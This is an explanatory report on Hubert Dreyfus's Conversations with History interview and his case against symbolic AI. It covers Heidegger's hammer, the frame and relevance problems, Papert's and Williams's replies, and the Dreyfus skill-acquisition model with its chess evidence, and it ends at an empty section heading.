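# Hubert Dreyfus on Conversations with History: the interview and its case against symbolic AI

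## The interview and the ideas it assumes

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught for almost fifty years at the University of California, Berkeley. From the 1960s on, he argued that the leading approach to artificial intelligence rested on a mistaken picture of the human mind. He made this case to a general audience on *Conversations with History*, a series of long video interviews hosted by the historian Harry Kreisler. He and Kreisler discussed why machines cannot become human.

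### The programme and the episode

Kreisler directed Berkeley's Institute of International Studies from 1974 to 2014. According to *Harry Kreisler*, a profile by the university's television channel, UCTV, he conceived the series in 1982 to preserve the intellectual ferment of the time through conversation. It first aired that year and has since grown to more than 650 interviews. It had reached 555 by April 2013, when two Berkeley professors interviewed him about his career for UCTV's *My Forty Years at Berkeley with Harry Kreisler* (2013).

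The interviews are unedited and usually cover a guest's life and work. UCTV's *Join In On Conversations With History* describes them as an in-depth look at each guest's life from childhood to the present. Many of the guests are diplomats, soldiers, economists or journalists, and a guide for history teachers, also titled *Conversations with History*, recommends the archive particularly for research in international relations. A philosopher talking about computers was therefore a slightly unusual guest. The format is also better suited to explaining how a guest came to hold a view than to defending that view against specialists.

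The published two-sentence description of the episode, which a blogger reposted in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2009), gives the topic as why machines cannot become human. It adds that Kreisler and Dreyfus discuss the role of philosophy in clarifying what being human means. Dreyfus's objection to AI depends on this second topic, because he draws his conclusions about machines from an account of what people do when they act intelligently.

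A viewer's note, *Dreyfus on Merleau-Ponty* (2009), has a little more detail. According to the note, Dreyfus discussed the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and how the body lets people "get a grip on reality", and he applied the idea to computers, AI and the internet. The note also contrasts two of his heroes. Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher Dreyfus studied for most of his career, was chiefly attacking Descartes's idea that the mind deals with the world through inner representations, whereas Merleau-Ponty's subject was always the body and its skills. The note is believable because it fits what Dreyfus published, but its few lines don't show how he argued in the interview. This report takes its claims about the recording from the published description and viewers' notes, not from a transcript, and takes the arguments from Dreyfus's own papers and books.

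The interview's date is uncertain. The viewer's note gives 1995, without confirmation from Berkeley or UCTV, and this may be a slip for 2005. Two details suggest the later year. Dreyfus's book *On the Internet* came out in 2001, and viewers recall talk of mirror neurones, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. Neuroscientists began using that name in print only in 1996. Neither detail is decisive, since many people were already arguing about cyberspace in 1995.

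Dreyfus later returned to the programme, and the two episodes are easy to confuse. UCTV's *Searching for Meaning in a Secular Age with Hubert Dreyfus* (2011), dated 23 May, is a 57-minute conversation with Dreyfus and his former student Sean Kelly about their book *All Things Shining*. In the book, they read Homer, the figure of Jesus and Melville for what different ages held sacred, and ask where a secular age can still find meaning. UCTV's summary of the episode does not mention machines.

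### From MIT to Berkeley

Dreyfus came to AI from philosophy. In the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam*, Kelly writes that Dreyfus, who was from Terre Haute, Indiana, wrote his undergraduate thesis on the philosophy of physics and then moved to European philosophy, an odd choice at Harvard in the 1950s. Research fellowships took him to Freiburg, Louvain and Paris. He met Heidegger, Sartre and Merleau-Ponty, but found the conversations disappointing and was more impressed by their books. Merleau-Ponty would discuss neither his early work nor his current work, and insisted on academic gossip.

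In 1960 Dreyfus began teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his courses included Heidegger's *Being and Time*, taught from a clandestine translation he had made with students and friends. Some students from MIT's AI laboratory, one of the main ones in the field, came to the course. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (2007), he recalls them telling him that philosophers had sat in their armchairs for over two thousand years and still did not understand intelligence, and that the AI Lab had taken over and was succeeding where they had failed. He introduces this speech with "in effect" and was writing some forty years later, so it is best read as the gist of several encounters. The challenge was fair, because if a program could reason, its builders would have a better claim to understand reasoning than anyone who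 had only written about it.

Dreyfus's younger brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. Brey (2001) relates that this connection led RAND to hire Dreyfus to evaluate its new AI programme. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of the field, led the research. Dreyfus dates the invitation to 1963, and Brey dates the writing of the report to 1964. RAND published it in 1965 as "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a title that conveys its verdict. The AI researchers at MIT objected to Dreyfus, which Kelly gives as part of the reason his tenure case there remained undecided. MIT eventually granted him tenure, and in 1968 he left for Berkeley.

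The report grew into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the book that made his name outside philosophy. The publisher Boom's author page, *Hubert L. Dreyfus*, lists revised editions in 1979 and 1992, the second titled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam*, his Berkeley colleague Hans Sluga recalls that Dreyfus sometimes described himself as an "applied" philosopher, and credits him with more than 80 interviews over his lifetime. The conversation with Kreisler was therefore one of many attempts to bring these ideas to people who would not read *Being and Time*.

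### Symbolic AI and its ancestors

At RAND, Dreyfus examined symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by manipulating explicit symbols according to explicit rules. The philosopher John Haugeland later named it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. Newell and Simon called a machine of this sort a physical symbol system.

For example, a symbolic program that had to deal with hammers would have an entry containing the symbol HAMMER, linked to symbols for the handle, head, weight, material and function (driving nails). A rule operating on such entries might be that if the goal is to join two boards, and there are nails and something whose function is driving nails, the program should plan to fetch both. The machine applies the rule by matching the forms of symbols, much as a pocket calculator adds numbers without using any information about what they count. Researchers in this tradition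 expected a program with enough entries and good enough rules to behave intelligently.

Dreyfus recognised the design, and he told the students that the laboratory had inherited much of philosophy rather than replacing it. *What Computers Can't Do* starts with Socrates, who asks Euthyphro for a rule by which to tell pious acts from impious ones. The list in the 2007 paper begins in the seventeenth century with Thomas Hobbes, who held that reasoning was calculating. If Hobbes is right, a machine that calculates over symbols is already reasoning. Descartes contributed the idea of mental representations, which in a program become entries in memory. Leibniz had hoped for a "universal characteristic", a set of primitive terms in which all knowledge could be expressed, and a programmer who defines HAMMER out of simpler symbols needs something similar. Kant held that concepts are rules. On that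 view, having the concept of a hammer means having a rule that sorts hammers from everything else, and a programmer can write such a rule into a program. The list ends with Gottlob Frege, who gave such rules a formal notation, and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Tractatus* posits logical atoms, the simplest units at which analysis stops.

Together, these ideas amount to a specification for a symbolic program. Dreyfus concludes that AI researchers were "turning rationalist philosophy into a research program" without realising it.

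"Rationalist" describes some of these philosophers only loosely. Textbooks usually place Hobbes among the empiricists, and Kant wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason* partly against the rationalists of his day. This matters little to Dreyfus's argument, which depends on an assumption the philosophers share, that understanding something means having an explicit representation of it and rules for using that representation. He also doesn't need to show that Newell and Simon had studied Leibniz closely, since he says only that they had learned from philosophers "directly and indirectly".

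A more serious difficulty is that an idea's ancestry does not make it false. A member of the AI Lab could have accepted the whole genealogy and replied that Leibniz had the right plan but lacked a computer. On that view the students were half right, since the philosophers had supplied a sketch and the engineers were about to make it work. The genealogy counts against symbolic AI only if the rationalist account of the mind had already failed as philosophy. Dreyfus thought it had, and that by building on it AI researchers "had condemned their enterprise to reenact a failure". He drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to support that premise.

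### The hammer in use

Both men worked in phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. A phenomenologist tries to describe how things appear to someone in the middle of an activity, before anyone theorizes about them. Heidegger's best-known example is the hammer.

A skilled carpenter nailing down a floor pays attention to the boards, not the hammer, and would struggle to say how heavy it is or what colour its handle is. Heidegger calls the way equipment shows up while we are absorbed in using it "ready-to-hand". If the hammer's head works loose, she stops to inspect it, and it now shows up as an object with properties, such as a certain weight, a wooden handle and a crack near the top. Heidegger calls the way things show up when we step back and look at them "present-at-hand". Philosophers had mostly started from this second attitude and treated use as something added to it.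 For Heidegger, absorbed use is basic, and the object with properties appears only when someone steps out of that use.

The symbolic program's entry for HAMMER describes the present-at-hand hammer. Dreyfus thinks that adding the hammer's function to the list of properties, as the example does, fails to fix this, for a reason that is the main idea he takes from Heidegger. Saying that a hammer has the function of hammering leaves out how hammers relate to nails and other equipment, the point of building anything, and the skill needed to use a hammer. The function is one more meaningless fact, like the hammer's weight and material. Heidegger made the same objection to "values", which he thought Descartes's followers had to add to a world of meaningless facts to restore its meaning. Dreyfus applies it to what the philosopher John Searle calls function predicates, labels for what a thing is used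 for.

Dreyfus at first took the ready-to-hand to be a class of things, namely equipment. By 2007, partly from rereading the work of the computer scientist Phil Agre, he had decided that it was not a class of things, and that a hammer lying in a drawer is not ready-to-hand. In absorbed action, he now thought, a person responds to a "for-what". Heidegger had said in a 1925 lecture course that the "for writing" and the "for going in and out" are given to us before the desk and the door. On Dreyfus's reading, someone leaving a room in the ordinary way responds to the possibility of going out and does not experience the door. This revision makes the programmer's task harder, because a program can store an entry for a door with a function attached, but it is much less clear what an entry for being drawn out of a room would contain.

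This is Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger, which critics called "Dreydegger". Sluga says it puts knowing how before knowing that and the body before the mind, and he finds American pragmatism in it as well as German phenomenology. Scholars of Heidegger may dispute the reading, but that doesn't affect the case against symbolic AI, which depends on whether the description of hammering is correct and hardly at all on who first gave it.

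A defender of symbolic AI can accept this description of how hammering seems to the carpenter and still deny that it matters. She may be following rules she isn't aware of, as a fluent speaker may follow rules of grammar without being able to state them. Her experience cannot rule this out, so an argument based only on her experience would be weak. The 2007 paper gives two reasons why nobody can build significance by attaching meanings to brute facts. The first, which the defender can answer, is that we do not experience brute facts. The second is that even if we did, no label attached to a fact could give it the significance it has in a particular situation. This second claim does not depend on where the facts and labels are stored or whether anyone is aware of them, so it applies to a program as much as to a carpenter.

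It also has consequences that people could look for in a laboratory. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, whose 2005 book *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* prompted the 2007 paper, praises Dreyfus for putting the dispute between Descartes and Heidegger to an empirical test. If the rationalists were right, programs built to their specification should have improved as their makers added facts and rules. Dreyfus expected the programs to stall and, guided by Heidegger, began to watch the AI laboratories for signs of it. The problem that struck him most was that researchers could not get their programs to pick out the stored facts that mattered.

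## Why stored facts and rules do not settle what is relevant

Dreyfus first set out this problem, though not yet under the name of relevance, in his RAND report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The report reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three, he found quick early results followed by a stall. Pattern recognition had started late, without easy successes, and had soon stalled too. He traced the trouble in all four to three things people do with information that he thought digital programs leave out.

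### What the early programs left out

Chess programs lacked what Dreyfus called fringe consciousness, a marginal awareness of things one isn't attending to, like the ticking of a clock that one notices only when it stops. His evidence was a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud, which begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook". Only then does the player start working through moves and replies, which Dreyfus calls "counting out". Dreyfus thought the player couldn't have found the rook by checking the pieces one by one, since people consider fewer than 100 positions per move. That is a poor argument, because looking over sixteen pieces doesn't involve considering any future positions. His better argument is that if the player had been counting out unconsciously, and doing it well, he could have continued until the best move popped into his head. If he had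 been doing it badly, there was little point in switching to a slow, conscious version of the same thing. A programmer could still reply that a rough, fast filter followed by a careful check is a sensible design.

Dreyfus's second example is about telling the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver worked on logic problems by reducing the difference between a starting formula and a goal. To help it plan, they and J. C. Shaw sorted the program's twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes (turning "P or P" into "P"), and four "inessential" ones, which make small changes (turning "P or Q" into "Q or P"). The program could then ignore the small changes, solve the simplified problem and use the solution as a plan. Dreyfus points out that the researchers did the sorting themselves, before the program ran. This is the best evidence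 in the paper because it identifies a specific insight that the researchers supplied to the program.

Translation programs could not tolerate ambiguity. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen," from a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. Readers take the pen to be a playpen because they know how big boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could do this, and he called the idea of giving the machine a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical." Current translation systems show that he was wrong about what programs could do, but he was right that grammar and a dictionary aren't enough to determine which kind of pen is meant. Dreyfus adds that people remove only as much ambiguity as they need to. "Stand near me" means something different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos,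 but no one needs an exact distance in either case.

### Four assumptions

Dreyfus also asked why researchers stayed optimistic. In 1965 he blamed a single "associationist assumption", that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. In *What Computers Can't Do* he distinguished four assumptions.

The biological assumption is that the brain works, at some level, with on/off switches like a digital computer's. Nerve cells seemed to support this, since a cell either fires or doesn't. But Dreyfus quotes a physiological finding that the junctions between cells can add up signals of different strengths before any impulse follows, which is closer to how an analogue device works. Symbolic AI depends little on this assumption, since a program might be intelligent without resembling a brain.

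According to the psychological assumption, the mind applies formal rules to symbols, whatever the brain is doing. Newell and Simon tested this by comparing a person's spoken reasoning with the steps of their program, and reported a complete explanation "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". Dreyfus asks what we would think of Galileo if his law of falling bodies had held for all but five objects. That is harsh on a first attempt at a model. His more serious complaint is that when the program took steps the person never mentioned, Newell and Simon supposed the person had taken them unconsciously. This is a reasonable working hypothesis, but a match that depends on assuming unconscious steps is not evidence that they occurred.

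Someone could give up the psychological assumption but keep the epistemological one, that formal rules valid in every context can express everything people know. This would be enough for AI, Brey explains, because a program could reproduce intelligent behaviour using rules that no person follows. An encyclopedia article, *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, attributes this position to John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. Dreyfus objects that rules need interpreting. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in November 1973, presents this objection as a regress. If a second rule determines how to apply the first, a third must determine how to apply the second. Dreyfus held, following Wittgenstein, that the regress ends in a shared practice, in which people simply go on in certain ways.

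The ontological assumption underlies the psychological and epistemological ones. It says that the world, so far as we can know it, consists of determinate elements, each independent of the others. If so, a programmer can store a description of the world piece by piece. Dreyfus objects that what counts as a fact depends on the situation, and Williams reads him as holding that there are no facts whatever apart from "situationally determined relevance". Williams considers this idealism and replies that there were trees before there were people. Dreyfus doesn't need so strong a claim. Indefinitely many things are true of a tree, and whether its height or its shade belongs in a description depends on whether someone means to fell it or sit under it.

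### A bet on a horse

Dreyfus illustrated the relevance problem in 1965 with the example of betting on a horse race. Bettors usually go by a horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. Dreyfus allows that a program with only these facts might beat the average handicapper. But occasionally something that hardly ever matters decides the race, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just had a fight with the owner.

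The programmer can add goldenrod to the list, but the list has no natural end. The program will never finish if it examines every fact that might matter, even just to dismiss it, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes lose a bet that an intelligent person would have won. Newell once suggested that a chess program should occasionally consider a type of move it normally skips, such as a queen sacrifice. This makes sense in chess because the rules fix all the possible moves. At the racetrack, the program would need a list of possibly relevant facts to sample from, and nobody could write one.

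### Frames and the regress

Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, thought that common sense was largely a matter of having enough facts. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls the number of facts as a few million, while the notes of his lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) give about 100,000. The number makes no difference to the argument, because a program can use its facts only if it can find the relevant ones.

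Minsky proposed using frames to find the relevant facts. A frame is a stored description of a typical situation, with its essential features and default values that the program assumes unless it learns otherwise. A birthday-party frame would include the information that guests bring presents for the person whose birthday it is and usually buy them at a shop.

In the lecture, Dreyfus tested this on a children's story that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had used. Penny and Janet go to buy presents for Jack's birthday, and Janet decides on a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". The frame lets a program infer that the new kite is for Jack, but not which kite "it" refers to. Grammar points to the kite mentioned last, the one Jack already owns, yet any four-year-old knows that the new one is going back. The programmer might add a rule that people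 don't want two things of the same kind. That is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and even that exception has exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles. It is also unclear which frame the rule belongs in, since it isn't specific to birthdays, gifts or household objects.

All this assumes that the program already has the right frame. The general argument goes as follows.

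1. To act intelligently, a program must use the stored facts that are relevant to its present situation.
2. Nothing in a stored fact marks it as relevant now, so the program needs some means of selecting it.
3. A frame will select the facts, provided it is the frame for the present situation.
4. To choose that frame, the program must recognise the situation, and so must tell which of its features matter.
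5. If only another frame can do this, the program needs a frame for choosing frames, then a frame for choosing that one, and so on.

Dreyfus concluded that frames lead to "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts".

The weak point is the "if only" in step 5. A programmer can stop the regress by having the word "birthday" call up the birthday frame directly. Dreyfus could answer that a fixed trigger works only in the cases its programmer foresaw. In a report about a bank's hundredth birthday, for example, the same word would wrongly lead the program to expect presents such as a kite. The argument therefore presents a dilemma. Either choosing a frame takes a further judgement of relevance, or a fixed trigger chooses the frame and goes wrong in unusual circumstances. This does not prove that frames are impossible, and we can learn how often a fixed trigger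 would go wrong only by building programs.

### The frame problem and micro-worlds

One version of the relevance problem is the frame problem, which arises for any program that keeps a description of a changing world, not just for programs that use Minsky's frames. When something changes, the program has to determine which stored facts still hold and which to update. Suppose a robot's description of a kitchen includes a cup on the table, a spoon in the cup and a closed window. The robot carries the cup to the sink. If it updates only the position of the cup, it will lose track of the spoon. If it checks everything it has stored, it will waste time on the window and thousands of other facts that the move couldn't have affected. A rule that contents travel with their container handles the spoon, but it fails if the cup tips over on the way. The programmer wants the robot to ignore the window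 without first having to consider whether to ignore it.

In the 1960s and early 1970s, programmers avoided this problem by building micro-worlds, artificial situations in which they chose in advance the few features that could matter. The best known was the world of Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which obeyed commands and answered questions about blocks and pyramids on a screen. Winograd had settled what was relevant before the program ran, much as Newell and his colleagues had when they sorted their twelve operations. Researchers hoped to expand micro-worlds until they covered everyday life, but according to Dreyfus there were no successful follow-ups. Expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules within a narrow field, benefited from keeping the restriction. MYCIN diagnosed blood diseases, and in the lecture Dreyfus grants that it succeeded, because the task did not require common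 sense.

### Papert's fallacies

The mathematician Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote the fullest early reply to Dreyfus. He had also arranged the chess match in which a program beat Dreyfus. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is often abusive, but several of its points are good.

He calls one of Dreyfus's mistakes the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus complains that a program which ignores some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will any bettor who is not superhumanly quick and well informed. This reply to the racing bet seems right, since human bettors don't examine an infinity of facts either, and they lose money. Dreyfus could still argue that people recover well from their ignorance, which is a claim about flexibility and doesn't depend on the number of facts being infinite. Someone who has never thought about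 goldenrod will see why it matters as soon as a stable hand mentions that the horse is sneezing, even if nobody had listed sneezing as relevant.

Papert also accuses Dreyfus of supposing that a computer can find an item only by reading through a whole list. No one looks up a telephone number that way, because the directory is in alphabetical order, and programmers had cleverer methods still. A large store of facts is therefore not an obstacle in itself. But Papert notes that alphabetical order doesn't help someone who has the number and wants the name. Dreyfus can answer that an index helps with the questions its maker had in mind, and "what do I know that bears on this?" is seldom one of them. Papert also admits that almost nothing was known about how fast a computer could search a long list of points for the ones nearest to a given point, a problem he thought crucial for retrieving information.

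His best technical point concerns circles. Dreyfus had argued that a word's meaning depends on its context and the context on its words, so that a program which must make every meaning determinate could never begin. Papert replies with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither unknown can be found before the other, but solving the equations together gives x = 100 and y = 1. He also cites Adolfo Guzmán's working program, which divided a drawing into separate solid objects by combining local clues that were each ambiguous alone. Mutual dependence, then, doesn't defeat a digital computer. Dreyfus could reply that the equations came with their unknowns already listed, and Guzmán's program with its types of clue already chosen. That reply returns to the question of who decides what is relevant, and it gives up the claim that circular dependence is itself the obstacle.

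Papert also found a plain error in Dreyfus's argument. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the figure point by point would "simply perceive the lines as equal". Papert reports that some real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction as the human one. To identify a line, a program must also examine the space around it, and what is there can distort the result. A digital machine works in discrete steps, but it doesn't follow, as Dreyfus assumed, that everything that influences its result must be explicit in it.

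Papert also asks whether a program plays bad chess "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". Nobody could answer that in 1968. Later experience favoured Dreyfus, at least for programs with hand-written knowledge. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992) describes the commonsense knowledge problem as unsolved for twenty years, and by 1998, according to Dreyfus, Minsky regarded AI as the hardest research problem science had ever undertaken. Dreyfus, unlike Papert, had predicted these twenty years of failure, though they don't prove that more knowledge would never have helped.

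### Williams's review

Williams was less interested in programming than in what the human abilities Dreyfus described were supposed to explain. Williams argues that telling the essential from the inessential is what solving a complex problem consists in, rather than a special method people use to solve it. Saying that machines can't do it therefore only repeats the claim that they can't solve such problems. If noticing the undefended rook means being able to arrange the data usefully, it is also part of solving the problem. If it means an experience in which the data seem to rearrange themselves, perhaps no machine could have it, but there is little reason to think a machine would need it.

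This objection is serious, and Dreyfus can answer only part of it. He could grant that he was redescribing problem solving and still point to the eight essential operations and the four inessential ones. His redescription showed how much of the task the programmers had done by hand, but it did not rule out a program that could do that work itself.

Williams also doubts Dreyfus's account of where the regress of rules is supposed to end. If it ends in certain facts about how people live, Dreyfus doesn't say whether these are facts about the species or about particular societies, and he gives no reason to think them inexplicable. Williams asks why we couldn't model them in a machine if we came to know them, or "some weak but adequate version of them". Dreyfus could answer that they are skills, and that a programmer who wrote them down as facts would restart the regress. That answer works against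 a program that stores a description of the skill and consults it, but not against a machine that has the skill without storing a description.

### Which computers the regress defeats

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that if the brain obeys physics and chemistry, a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle solve the equations that describe it. He compared this to calculating how a chemical solution reaches equilibrium. The computer goes through discrete steps and the solution does not, so he was right that a successful calculation wouldn't show that the solution, or the brain, was following a program. But a computer running the calculation for a whole brain ought to produce the brain's responses to what matters, without any stored rules about relevance. Dreyfus dismissed the idea for practical reasons, not because of the regress. Nobody knew the equations, and solving them would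 take far too long.

The regress therefore threatens only programs that store their knowledge as separate explicit facts and use further explicit facts to select among them. Dreyfus came to make roughly the same distinction. In a 1988 paper in *Daedalus*, he and his brother distinguish researchers who used computers to manipulate symbols from those who used them to model the brain, as learned neural networks do. The paper opens with a remark by David Rumelhart and Donald Norman that information is better thought of as "evoked" than "found". A system that works this way doesn't look up its knowledge, so it doesn't need a frame to direct the search.

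A system that avoids the regress may still be unable to tell what is relevant. From 1986 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks described robots that consulted their sensors instead of a stored model of the world, so they had no description to keep up to date. Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi responded to a block according to the block's role at that moment, such as being close enough to kick. Dreyfus thought both approaches were an advance but said they avoided the frame problem without solving it. Brooks's robots reacted to a small set of fixed features, and Pengi's designers had determined in advance everything that could matter in its game. Neither could learn that something new had become important. People do this all the time, and Dreyfus took his explanation of how from Merleau-Ponty's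 account of the body.

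## How skill depends on the body

Dreyfus uses the example of a teacher in a classroom to explain why the frame problem doesn't trouble people in familiar surroundings. An experienced teacher ignores most of what is in the room, such as the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks, but notices the marks on the blackboard. If the room becomes too warm, the teacher opens a window, often without having thought about the temperature. Nobody has to work out that writing "open windows" on the board won't affect the windows. The teacher ignores the chalk dust because experience of classrooms has changed what stands out, not because the teacher has stored the fact that chalk dust is irrelevant.

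Dreyfus uses the term "skilful coping" for practised action that responds directly to a situation without deliberation. He says that the windows of a stuffy room "solicit" us to open them. The word describes how the room feels to the person in it.

### Getting a better grip

Merleau-Ponty thought that people and higher animals always tend towards a maximal grip on their situation. A visitor to a gallery moves back from a large picture, or closer to a small one, until both the whole and its details are clear. She doesn't measure the distance and seldom decides to move. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) applies the idea to a tennis stroke. A beginner makes an effort to keep the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert absorbed in a game feels her arm go up and the racket take the right angle, though she couldn't say what that angle is. When something is slightly off,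 she senses only a tension that eases as she moves. People often feel no such tension, and Dreyfus compares this to flying by a radio beacon that signals only when the plane strays off course, so that its silence also guides the pilot.

John Searle held that an action requires a goal that the agent has in mind, or at least could bring to mind. Otherwise, he thought, nothing would distinguish a tennis player's stroke from a movement that a scientist caused with an electrode in her brain. Dreyfus replies that the player can stop if she wants to, and that her movement feels drawn out of her by the situation on the court rather than by her own intention. He borrows an analogy from Merleau-Ponty to show how she could reach a goal she doesn't represent. The bits of soap in a bubble respond only to local forces, yet together they form a sphere. The analogy shows that a system can reach a definite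 result without representing it, but it doesn't show that tennis players do so.

A study of flight instructors is better evidence. Dreyfus writes in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996) that the instructors taught beginners to scan their instruments in a fixed order, and believed they did so themselves. When Air Force psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes during simulated flights, the order varied from situation to situation and seemed to follow no rule. The instructors can't have been aiming at a pattern they didn't know about, though they may have been following a more complicated rule that the psychologists missed.

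Each success or failure also changes how the next situation looks. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the intentional arc. Someone who has learned her way around a city doesn't have to consult a stored map at each corner, because the streets now look like the way home or the way to work. Dreyfus contrasts this with the view that we understand a scene by recalling similar ones. That view leads to the same regress as frames, because any scene resembles countless others in some respect, and a person could find the right memory only if she had already recognised what mattered in the present scene.

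Dreyfus uses a chair to illustrate three ways the body contributes to the arc. A chair can look like something to sit on because human bodies get tired and bend in the right places. It looks that way only to someone who has learned to sit, and only in a culture where people sit on chairs, which he says people in traditional Japan did not do. Yet he concedes that a being with no body could master chess by playing on an imagined board. It would need some way to perceive or imagine positions, act on them and take in the results. For a skill like chess, then, "embodiment" means little more than acting and getting feedback.

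### From novice to expert

To show how the arc develops, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five stages an adult goes through when learning a skill from an instructor. One of their examples is driving.

A novice driver gets rules based on features that anyone can recognise, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. As Dreyfus told Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, a driver who stuck to this rule would stall on hills. The advanced beginner changes gear when the engine sounds strained, a sound that is easier to learn from a few examples than from a description.

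By the third stage, competence, the driver notices more than he can deal with, so he has to choose a plan to determine what he can ignore. Leaving a motorway on a curved slip road, he considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, and decides that he is going too fast. Then he decides whether to ease off the accelerator, lift his foot altogether or brake. Because the choice was his, he is relieved if he gets round the curve and shaken if he skids.

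A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain sees immediately that he is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do. The expert slows down by the right amount without comparing alternatives, and usually without being aware of it. In a later restatement of the model, B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus (2021) describe a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated performers.

Relief and alarm strengthen responses that worked and weaken those that didn't. In the interview, Dreyfus mentions Patricia Benner's research on nurses, in which those who found it too painful to face their failures treated nursing like a business, never got beyond competence and burned out. The model also suggests a flaw in symbolic programs. They apply rules to features that mean the same in every context, as a novice does, so adding rules gives them more information without taking them beyond the novice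 stage.

The evidence for the stages is weak. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, point out that the brothers relied mostly on anecdotes and on readers' own experience. The brothers accepted that people are often expert in one part of a field and less fluent in another, but this makes it hard to say what stage anyone is at. In physics, experts approach problems more abstractly than novices do, whereas the model has learners moving from abstract rules to concrete situations. However, the case against symbolic AI needs only the claim that fluent experts have stopped applying rules, not all five stages.

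### The chess master who added numbers

The brothers tested this claim informally. They asked Julio Kaplan, a former international junior champion, to add up numbers that came at about one per second while he played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker, but still master-level, player. Dreyfus reports that Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games and played with a coherent long-range strategy. Since the adding took up almost all of Kaplan's capacity for analysis, Dreyfus concluded that he had no time to construct plans.

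The test involved only one player, and Gobet and Chassy complain that the brothers reported too little for readers to evaluate it. They didn't give the difference in strength between the two players or compare Kaplan's moves with his normal play, and the setting may have distracted his opponent. Gobet and Chassy also cite a larger, controlled experiment from 1995, in which Robbins and colleagues found that a demanding second task made players choose substantially worse moves. The positions in that experiment called for short-term calculation, so a defender could say that Kaplan won by strategy alone, but Gobet and Chassy think this unlikely because nearly every master game has moments when calculation is crucial.

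Dreyfus's critics don't doubt that intuition is important. Results in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, share 81 per cent of their variance with ratings in standard chess, so players who do well with time to think mostly do well without it. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, distinguishes a strong view, that experts use no rules at all in their domain, from a weaker one, that they use both rules and implicit know-how. He thinks Dreyfus held the strong view, but the chess evidence fits the weaker one better. Dreyfus did allow that experts, when surprised, fall back on the methods of the merely competent. But Gobet (2018) objects that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus said both that experts calculate when things aren't going normally and that they don't, without explaining when each applies. If so, almost any result would fit their theory.

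### Calculation without awareness

Even a flawless performance by Kaplan would not have ruled out unconscious rules. A defender of symbolic AI can argue that the chess master and the carpenter both follow such rules, since the brain isn't "wonder tissue" and the defender sees no other way it could work.

Dreyfus replies that simulated neural networks work differently. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between simple units until each input produces a suitable output. A network trained to output moves for chess positions will also respond to positions that weren't in its training. It does this without searching memory for a similar position or first determining in what respect two positions are alike.

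This answers the question "how else could it work?" by giving Dreyfus, at most, an alternative to unconscious rules. It doesn't show that brains do work like this, or that the expert isn't computing, since a neural network computes too.

Herbert Simon explained the same fluency with rules. He thought that chess players learn many small patterns of pieces, or "chunks", together with the moves that tend to suit them, so that recognising a chunk brings a move to mind. The Dreyfus brothers objected that a position contains several chunks, which may suggest different moves, and that an expert responds to the position as a whole.

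Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, tested the two explanations on 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. The players saw each of 56 positions for five seconds and judged which side was ahead, and by how much. The researchers measured the players' errors by comparing these judgements with a chess program's. Skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the errors, which is good evidence for expert intuition. But players judged positions with about 16 pieces more accurately than positions with about 25. Chassy and colleagues had predicted this difference from the theory that experts build up their view of a position from chunks. They took the Dreyfuses' theory to imply no difference, because it holds that experts don't start from parts. The result is only mild evidence against the brothers' theory, because someone who takes in a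 position as a whole might also find a crowded board harder.

### Robots, a video game and a rabbit

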